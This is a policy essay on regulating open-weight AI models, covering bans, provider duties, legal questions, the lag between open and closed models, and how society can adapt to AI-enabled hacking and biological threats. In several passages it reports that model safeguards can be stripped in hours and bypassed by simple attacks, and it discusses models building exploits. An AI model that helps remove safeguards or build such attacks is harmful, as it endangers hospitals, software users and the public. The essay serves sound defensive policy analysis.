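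Such a ban would mainly stop people who obey the law. R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. A ban would probably do little more than delay a criminal group with engineers. But it could still prevent some harm, because ease of use matters for an angry teenager who would never look beyond the first website.

A ban works best before a model is published, but a government can impose one in advance only on developers within its jurisdiction. 10a Labs found that models of Chinese origin made up 43% to 55% of new uploads each quarter from spring 2025 onward. A US law that stopped only American developers from publishing weights would leave at least that share of the supply unaffected.

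### Duties on companies that run models

Inference providers are easier to regulate than individuals because they have registered offices and paying customers. They are also the main way to use the largest open-weight models. A law could require them to screen requests for help with weapons and serious hacking, as the developers of leading closed models already do. It could also make them verify anyone who wants a version of a highly capable model with its safeguards removed, and keep records long enough to investigate abuse.

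The law would have to distinguish between kinds of hosting. A company that sells answers from a model it has chosen handles every request, so it can check each one. But a company that only rents out computers normally can't see what the customer is running, so it can only check who the customer is.

Under voluntary controls, a careful provider may lose customers to a competitor that checks nothing. If the law held every provider in a large market to the same standard, careful providers would lose fewer. Small providers would find the costs hardest to bear, and everyone's requests would become less private. A determined attacker could still go to a provider abroad.

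### Release thresholds based on testing

A government could also limit which models developers may publish, based on what the models can do. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer's freedom to publish depends on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Under such a system, a developer might be free to publish a weak model, but a model that gave novices real help with biological weapons might have to stay on the developer's own servers.

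A release threshold would be of little use unless testers first tried to make the model dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Testers would also need to leave a margin for error, because attackers can improve a model after release with better tools or more training. A wide margin would prevent the release of some useful and fairly harmless models.

Developers also need the threshold to be public so they can plan for it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's new framework as a de facto licensing system for AI models. As of mid-October 2026, the administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered.

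### Whether model weights are speech

A US rule requiring permission to publish model weights may conflict with the First Amendment. In the best-known precedent, the State Department used its export rules to refuse Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, permission to share an encryption program he had written. A federal district court decided that both his academic paper and the program's source code were speech, as Lawfare recounts. It held that the restriction on the paper was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before publication.

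Legal writers disagree about whether the same reasoning applies to weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on sharing weights targets what the weights do, and that weights generally express nothing. Courts have repeatedly upheld limits of this kind even on source code, which is far more expressive. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech because of how they are made and what they consist of. The government would then have to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that it has a compelling reason for the rule and has drawn it as narrowly as possible.

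The case for treating weights as a tool seems stronger. A programmer can learn how source code works by reading it, but a person can learn almost nothing from reading a list of 2.8 trillion numbers. But researchers publish and study weights to share knowledge, and a court could consider that more important.

Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. In US law, such protections usually include clear criteria, a short deadline for decisions and quick access to a court. An unpublished framework would have trouble meeting the requirement for clear criteria.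 Duties on inference providers are probably easier to defend, because they regulate a commercial service and leave people free to publish.

### The dispute in the United States

In July 2026, the argument over open weights became a public dispute within the AI industry. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter by Huang and others that leaders from across the industry joined, compares open models to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The letter argues that open models improve security, spread innovation and make countries less dependent on others. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that US rules penalising open models would favour closed models at home and let other countries take the lead in open ones.

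Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, so it has a financial interest in this argument. The comparison with software is also incomplete. Volunteers can fix flaws in open-source software, and most users want the fixes, but people who use a model with its safeguards removed don't want anyone to restore its refusals.

Anthropic sells closed models and would gain commercially from restrictions on its open rivals, but it says it opposes a ban on open weights. It warns that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI for military superiority and severe repression. It argues that this danger does not depend on whether a model's weights are public, and that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. This is a good reason not to expect a ban to restrain foreign governments, but it does not address criminals who download a published model. Techdirt's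 *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

Others want risk reviews to cover open models as well as closed ones. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers who publish capable video models without filtering the training data or adding safeguards contribute to harm they could have foreseen and reduced. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip models themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that offering stripped models to everyone without restriction is different. Some members of Congress are also concerned, and in April 2026 House lawmakers attended a demonstration of stripped models organised by a research centre that the Department of Homeland Security supports.

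A review that applied the same standard to every model would still affect open models more, because only the developer of a closed model can rely on classifiers and monitoring to meet that standard. Supporters of open models see this as a penalty on openness, while supporters of review think it accurately reflects the risk.

The two sides also disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Restrictions immediately burden easily identified users. Waiting is better if the models turn out to be harmless, but a government that waits for proof of serious harm can't then withdraw the model that caused it. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for biological weapons, where the first serious incident could be catastrophic. It is weaker for frequent, small-scale harms, since governments can learn from the early cases.

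### China's mix of openness and control

China's decisions may affect the supply of open models more than any American law, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source. The Wire China (2026) reports that he warned in the same speech about how fast AI is advancing, and suggests that Beijing may now need to limit open models.

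According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters reported nine days before the speech that China's Commerce Ministry had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models of Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in meetings with the companies. The options included barring public release. Beijing has since announced draft export controls, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes as a sign of a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models.

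Open release has helped Chinese companies win users abroad, but it also gives foreign competitors and armed forces free access to the companies' best work. A government could therefore restrict publication for economic or military reasons even if it cared little about misuse. If China stopped its companies from publishing their best models, new models with their safeguards removed would probably fall further behind the frontier. Universities and businesses in many other countries would lose their main alternative to American services, but anyone who had downloaded earlier Chinese models could keep using and altering them.

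## How long restriction delays the spread of a capability

Controls on chips, repositories and releases can delay a capability's spread but can seldom prevent it permanently. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide, uncontrolled availability. During this time, people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

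Toner expects restriction to do no more than delay the spread of a capability, because the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

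### What the buffer consists of

The buffer $B$ has three parts:

$$B = T_{\text{match}} + T_{\text{strip}} + T_{\text{run}}$$

$T_{\text{match}}$ is the time until an open-weight model has the capability, $T_{\text{strip}}$ is the time until someone removes that model's safeguards, and $T_{\text{run}}$ is the further time until enough people can afford to run the model.

Having to strip a model's safeguards adds almost no delay. An expert needed about 10 hours to strip Kimi K2.5, and some models hardly need stripping. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks.

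The time until people can afford to run the model depends on who they are. A criminal group can rent the necessary chips on the day the weights come out, so the whole buffer for that group is little more than $T_{\text{match}}$, the lag between closed and open models. Someone who will only use a home computer has to wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year, so the whole buffer for that person could last up to a year.

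### The lag in hacking

AISI measured this lag for hacking in July 2026 with two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what compiled code does. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones suited to an expert with more than 10 years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The other test was the simulated 32-step network attack that AISI also used to test Kimi K3. Each model attempted it 10 times.

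AISI then looked for closed models with similar results and compared release dates.

| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on narrow tasks | Closest closed model on the network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

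AISI concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The four-month and seven-month figures come from different tests, so the range is not a margin of error. The range also fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which performed worse than a seven-month-old model that was not the best at hacking when it was new.

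AISI puts less weight on the network result because the test used few simulated networks. A model might also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who waits a few months can therefore make many more attempts for the same money.

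AISI warns against extrapolating from the result. GLM-5.2 had matched closed models from February 2026, but in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded. In July, nobody knew whether open models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

### Two open models after the April jump

UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models on the network attack. On average, the US models reached step 28.5 and K3 reached step 17. The best of the US models completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of 10, while K3 completed it in one. On a test of writing programs that exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser, the leading US models averaged 76%, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

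The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so these figures compare K3 with what the companies have built, not with what an ordinary customer can use. The figures also can't be converted into a delay in months. The two institutes based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark and gave it a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models.

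Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who published their analysis through Anthropic, judge that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building a complete attack on a software flaw by itself. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights, the buffer for that capability lasted a little under five months.

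Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that an open rival is dangerous, but outside testers also rated GLM-5.3 highly. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though the leading models did better.

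Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for the same model, based on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The two estimates measure different things, since an open model can build working attacks before it matches everything Mythos Preview could do. For a hospital whose software has a known flaw, when the first working attacks become possible matters more than the overall score.

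### Estimates for other abilities

Several groups have measured the lag for abilities other than hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index of general ability built to compare models over several years. The table lists their results with Epoch AI's.

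| Ability | Published | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| General, best open model | December 2026 | 2 months at release | Raschka |

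The last row refers to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. When its weights came out on 4 November, it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The 64-day figure is the better measure of the buffer, since that is how long only closed models had that level of ability.

Many of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on those whose questions are private. One likely explanation is that developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. None of the estimates in the table covers biology, where a long delay would matter most.

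A trend is also hard to find. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models lag closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the gap has narrowed since January 2025, but *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest in that month, when DeepSeek released R1.

The AI company Doubleword averaged open models' lag behind closed ones over 18 benchmarks and found that it barely changed over time, staying just under five months. In coding, however, the lag fell from 15 months to one or two. Despite the steady average, Doubleword's *Prediction* forecast that an open model at the frontier would be released on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open model scored 337 points and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

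Extrapolating from Mozilla's figures gives a similar forecast, but Doubleword's experience is a good reason not to rely on it. The length of tasks that open models can complete has doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

### The dispute over widening the lag

The AI researcher Sayash Kapoor expects American restrictions on models and chips to delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most. Much of his case responds to some people in the United States who believe that Chinese companies keep up only through distillation (training on American models' answers) and would fall behind if they lost access. Kapoor replies that the gap has not grown even though American companies have already tried to prevent distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' full reasoning,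 and Anthropic has barred Chinese customers.

He also thinks that Chinese companies have improved their training methods more than American observers admit, and that cutting them off might push them to invent more. The main techniques are widely understood, and job advertisements reveal much of what the leading companies plan to do next. Once one developer has shown that something is possible, others know it is worth the effort. Kapoor compares this to the four-minute mile, which many runners managed after the first did.

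Finally, people can improve a model's performance without a large training run by fine-tuning it, letting it work for longer or writing better software to plan its steps and handle its tools. This could end a buffer without any new release. Toner raises this as a risk to her own strategy, since a new technique might suddenly make models that everyone already has much better at hacking.

GLM-5.3 supports this last argument. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built it on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the gains to more post-training. The post-training still took chips, but Z.ai did not have to repeat the most expensive stage of training.

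The opposing case is that Chinese developers depend on help that the United States could cut off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best answers from Claude Fable and of having access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by export controls. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks both the best chips and enough data to build a competitive frontier model. According to Kapoor, Anthropic has argued to US senators that action against distillation and better enforcement of export controls would keep advanced capabilities from becoming broadly available.

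If distillation explains the short lag, open models should be weakest at whatever closed models refuse to do. K3 fits this prediction. It was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index but far behind on hacking, where Anthropic's classifiers block many of the answers that Moonshot would have needed to copy. The Decoder calls this explanation plausible. Alternatively, Moonshot may have put less effort into K3's hacking ability.

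Z.ai's models fit the prediction less well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking, where distillation should have helped least. Since Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, Z.ai probably could not have copied enough of its answers to explain GLM-5.3, though it might have learned from weaker models.

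Kapoor's prediction that Chinese developers would stay a few months behind has held so far. But smugglers have evaded the chip controls, and companies may have found ways around the bans on distillation, so nobody can tell from this record how far behind Chinese developers would be under restrictions that were harder to evade.

American open models give a rough estimate of how much time a successful restriction could gain. On 3 December the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If Chinese companies had published nothing comparable, open models would have been about six months behind in general ability instead of three. Amazon can buy advanced chips legally, so access to chips alone does not bring a developer to the frontier. The comparison suggests that restriction could add months to the buffer, but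 it is not evidence that it could add years.

### How long society is exposed

Whether a few extra months matter depends on how long defenders need. If they need $N$ months to prepare and the buffer lasts $B$ months, the period of exposure is:

$$E = \max(0, N - B)$$

Suppose defenders need nine months to protect hospitals against a new kind of attack. The middle of AISI's range gives a buffer of 5.5 months, so attackers have the capability for 3.5 months before the hospitals are ready. Extending the buffer by three months, or finishing the work three months sooner, would cut the exposure to half a month.

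Toner also suggests that defenders start earlier. Companies already test how much their models help people with biological weapons, and a clear warning from these tests lets defenders begin before the capability fully arrives. In the example, a warning three months ahead would again reduce the exposure to half a month.

Real delays vary, so a fixed number of months can give false confidence. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates the chance of success when a developer gives selected defenders a model first and publishes the weights later. The model assumes that defenders and attackers each have a constant chance per month of reaching their goal. Defenders succeed if they finish before attackers obtain a substitute and before the weights come out:

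$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda)\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of months before the developer publishes the weights, $\mu$ is one divided by the average number of months defenders need to finish, and $\lambda$ is one divided by the average number attackers need to find another model. If defenders need 9 months on average and attackers need 5.5, defenders have a 31% chance of finishing in time when the developer waits six months. Even if the developer never published the weights, the chance would rise only to 38%, because attackers would probably find another model first.

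Commey argues more broadly that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get the capability. A government agency may steal a model or build its own, while a small hospital has to wait. Restriction can therefore delay defenders longer than the attackers it targets, although it may still stop many opportunists who would never find a substitute.

### When a company keeps a model to itself

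All the measured lags start from the day a closed model becomes public. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a capability may have existed for longer than the lag suggests.

Whether this extra time helps depends on who can use it and on how rivals catch up. Suppose a company finishes a model and keeps it internal for three months, and defenders still need nine months. If rivals need to see or copy the public model, the open version arrives 5.5 months after release, or 8.5 months after the company finished. If rivals advance independently, the open version arrives 5.5 months after the company finished, whatever the company does. The table shows the months of exposure in each case.

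| | Rivals learn from the public release | Rivals advance independently |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders get access as soon as the model is finished | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Defenders get access at public release | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Secrecy alone never helps in this example, and it nearly doubles the exposure if rivals are advancing independently. Delay helps only when defenders can use the model in the meantime and rivals are waiting to learn from it. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If Anthropic had kept the model entirely internal, the defenders would have started later, and Z.ai might still have published GLM-5.3 on the same date.

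### Absolute capability and relative lead

Some dangers depend on whether an attacker's model has reached a certain level, regardless of how good other models are. Toner's examples are models that could help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. If the models attackers can get trail the frontier by a constant lag, such a danger is delayed once, by the length of that lag. The capability then remains available, because further progress at the frontier does not make the older model less useful to a terrorist.

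In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that criminals who run an open model privately can direct teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in, with no host to notice. A stronger model that Anthropic keeps under control does not change what they can do with the open one.

Other dangers depend on how far one side's models are ahead of the other's, as when attackers and defenders search the same program for flaws. If defenders' models stay some months ahead, they can expect to keep finding many of the flaws first. This advantage grows when progress speeds up. At the rate Mozilla measured for closed models, a model 4.4 months ahead can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. If task length doubled twice as fast, the same lead would allow tasks about three times as long.

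Faster progress has the opposite effect on dangers that depend on absolute capability. If a new dangerous capability appeared every three months and each took nine months to prepare for, defenders would always be working on three at once. Toner doubts that society would cope well if several new threats arrived together.

Hacking involves both kinds of danger, and defenders who find a flaw first can lose that lead before it protects anyone. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes $1,000 attacks on Firefox in which this happened. Defenders had found the flaws first, but GLM-5.3 could locate them from the published fixes before users had received the update.

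## Making society harder to harm

A delay protects people only if somebody uses it to repair software, tighten checks or prepare hospitals. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set out the framework for this layer of protection in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They take an AI capability and the extent of its spread as given, and ask what else society could change to reduce the damage it does. They call such changes adaptation, and they call a society resilient if it can keep making them.

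A companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, compares this with road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though cars were no slower and the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving made driving less deadly.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. A developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Refusal training, data filtering and chip controls act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the last three. Avoidance makes the harmful use more difficult or costly, defence stops it from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it does succeed.

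Suppose a spy uses a model to write personalized emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords. The company can make this harder by keeping its staff's contact details private. It can defend itself by training staff and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep some false documents on its servers, so a thief can't trust what he has stolen.

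The same three questions apply to very different harms:

| Harm | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Catch and prosecute attackers | Fix flaws in software | Restore systems from backups |
| Biological attack | Screen orders for DNA | Detect outbreaks early, wear respirators | Treat patients, develop vaccines |
| Fraud | Prosecute fraudsters | Filter messages, delay suspicious payments | Refund victims |
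| Sexual deepfakes | Criminalise making and sharing them | Very little | Remove copies, support victims |

A list like this helps people think of options, but it doesn't show how well any of them works. Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about the merits of their examples. Evidence has to come from particular cases, and cyberattacks provide the most.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, had both been in the software for more than a decade.

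The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains the delay in fixing one flaw. A developer found the first signs of it in 2024, but nobody knew how to turn it into an attack. Every proposed repair also had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software. The security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

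On 30 July 2026, the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP as part of an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later, a Calif researcher reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. The repair then took 71 days, although it was the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation.

Installing fixes takes even longer. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, used versions too old to receive the fix, so their owners would first have to upgrade. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get the fix.

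Even operators who wanted to act quickly spent release day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had been installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

AI has sped up the search for flaws far more than the later steps. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member reads every report and tries to reproduce the problem before reaching a verdict. The PHP Foundation uses AI to check reports and group similar ones, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. AI also adds to the workload. Between July and mid-October, the team published 15 confirmed flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were mistaken, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

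### Why mass attacks had not followed by 26 October

The maintainers had planned to keep the flaws secret until the release, but news of them leaked two days early. Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. The Foundation says Chainguard, a software distributor, then released the fix before everyone else, which gave attackers a chance to study it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions. The Foundation brought its own release forward by a day.

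In *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, Arghire (2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell came on 17 October, four days before the fix, and that mass activity followed soon after the fix came out.

Yet the wave of break-ins many experts expected had not happened by 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that one laboratory's monitoring systems had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses. The only confirmed successes were 35 break-ins on decoy servers, which a researcher had set up to be easy targets.

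This was encouraging, but five days is a short time, and a company might not know or admit that someone had broken in. The security firm Trail of Bits also had an attack that its chief executive described as reliable on ordinary servers. The firm had not released it, but its existence meant someone else could probably build one.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits both preparation and luck with limiting the harm. The maintainers had given the fix to the largest hosting companies in advance, so many websites were protected before the public announcement. The flaws were also difficult to exploit. Maintainers can prepare the same way again, but they can't count on the next flaw being difficult to exploit, especially as attackers get better models.

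Two days after the fixes, someone made another serious PHP flaw public. Nearly four weeks later, on 19 November, the maintainers were still preparing a fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

### What early access gave defenders

Several of the people who examined PHP had tools that most attackers lacked. Earlier in 2026, the Foundation arranged a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and it later used an OpenAI tool to check reported attacks. The maintainers received the working attack 67 days before Amazon recorded the first attempt against a server, and they used that time to write the fix and protect the largest hosts.

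It is harder to say how much of this lead came from early access. Whittaker suggests that the first attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them independently. If they stole the details, the long process of sharing the fix helped cause the attacks it was meant to prevent, but if they found the flaws themselves, the audit may have prevented a disaster.

Defenders who were given strong models first have also found many flaws elsewhere, more than 10,000 with Mythos Preview. But this count is a poor measure of how much safer people are, because a hospital remains exposed to a flaw until it installs the fix. PHP's maintainers needed 71 days just to produce a fix.

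The organisations with the weakest defences may not benefit at all. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan single out schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They consider AI companies' existing programmes for defenders important but insufficient, and want AI-assisted security testing for these organisations and rewards for people who report flaws in their systems. A small hospital probably also needs simpler help, such as a technician or a hosting company that installs its updates.

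### The danger of patching too quickly

An update can break the system it is meant to protect, so administrators like to test updates first. But the delay gives attackers time to work backwards from the published fix, as in the $1,000 attacks on Firefox.

Suppose three days of testing an update would reduce the chance that it causes an outage from 5% to 1%. If a break-in would do as much damage as an outage, the delay is worthwhile only while the chance of a break-in is below about 1.3% a day, which is the 4 percentage points saved divided by three days. If a break-in would be ten times as damaging, the limit falls to about 0.13% a day. As models make attacks quicker to build, administrators will more often have to install updates with little testing.

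Some companies and governments already face this choice. On the day of the PHP release, they took hundreds of websites offline because of the flaws. In November, a series of outages hit several large American organisations. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on the rush to fix flaws found by AI. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack.

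Hurried changes are riskiest where many systems depend on one another. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents in complex, closely connected systems are inevitable because nobody can foresee how failures will interact. Administrators can limit the damage by updating a few machines first and keeping a quick way to undo the change. They can also block suspicious traffic while they test. These measures require staff but little technology.

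### Changing the encryption itself

Replacing an encryption method is harder than fixing a flaw in one program, because websites, banks, phones and their suppliers all have to support the new method. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says they found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, told the US government first and are withholding their methods.

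The weaknesses do not affect newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had originally planned. The National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their own switch.

This is close to the best case for defenders. The companies found the problem before any known attack, and the replacement already existed. But even two of the richest technology companies don't expect to finish the change until 2027, and a small bank that depends on old equipment may take much longer.

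Delay in adopting new encryption standards does additional harm, because the standards protect only messages sent after the switch. Someone who has copied earlier messages can still read them if he later learns how to break the old encryption.

### Whether stronger models help attackers or defenders more

Kapoor and Narayanan expect defenders to cope with AI-assisted hacking if governments invest enough, because defenders have coped with similar changes before. For years, automated testing tools have found software flaws on a scale that no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them, partly because they had better access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such changes can be painful, as in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

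The comparison is convincing for maintained software. Once a fix reaches every user, the flaw is gone, so better models can help developers remove old flaws and check new code before they release it. Defenders can also start early. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two US government research agencies invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws became widespread.

Nobody fixes the flaws in abandoned software, so the hundreds of thousands of servers on unsupported versions of PHP will become easier to attack each time a better model becomes available. Stronger models will therefore probably make well-maintained systems safer and neglected ones more vulnerable. Automatic updates and funding to replace old systems would move more organisations into the safer group.

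### Biological attacks and the need for materials

A model can explain how to do laboratory work but can't supply the materials. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack also requires specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Controls on access to any of these therefore work whichever model the attacker uses, even if someone has restored the biological knowledge that was filtered out of it.

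Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one of the most useful controls. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. If a company finds a match, its staff can ask who the customer is and why they need the DNA. Physical DNA is easier to control than model weights because a customer can't download another copy.

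Screening software works best on sequences that resemble known threats. AI protein design tools can make it less effective by producing sequences that look unfamiliar but may behave like those threats. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) cites research published in *Science* that exposed this problem and helped to patch it. After the patch, the software still missed about 3% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so the result doesn't show how many of the missed sequences would have been dangerous.

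The larger gap in DNA screening is coverage. If one in five orders went to companies that don't screen, a fifth of all orders would go unscreened even if the other companies' software were perfect. Machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory create a similar gap unless the manufacturer builds screening into them.

The US has tried to get more synthetic DNA orders screened by setting conditions on research funding. A 2024 federal framework required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. It did not cover people who paid with private money, who could include an attacker. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Requiring every seller to screen orders would cover private buyers too, but someone could still order from a country without such a rule.

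Other laws can hinder preparation. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that US export rules can treat a conversation with a foreign expert as an export, even if both people are in the same American office. Permission to share sensitive biological information can take a month or more, while AI companies usually want to finish testing a model within weeks. A company may therefore leave out foreign experts or test less thoroughly. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a narrow exception for approved organisations, with background checks and records that the government can inspect.

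### Detection and protective equipment

Some attackers may get past these controls or use materials that don't require a DNA order. Early detection then gives hospitals and governments more time to respond. For example, laboratories can test sewage for signs of disease or look for unfamiliar genetic material in samples from travellers.

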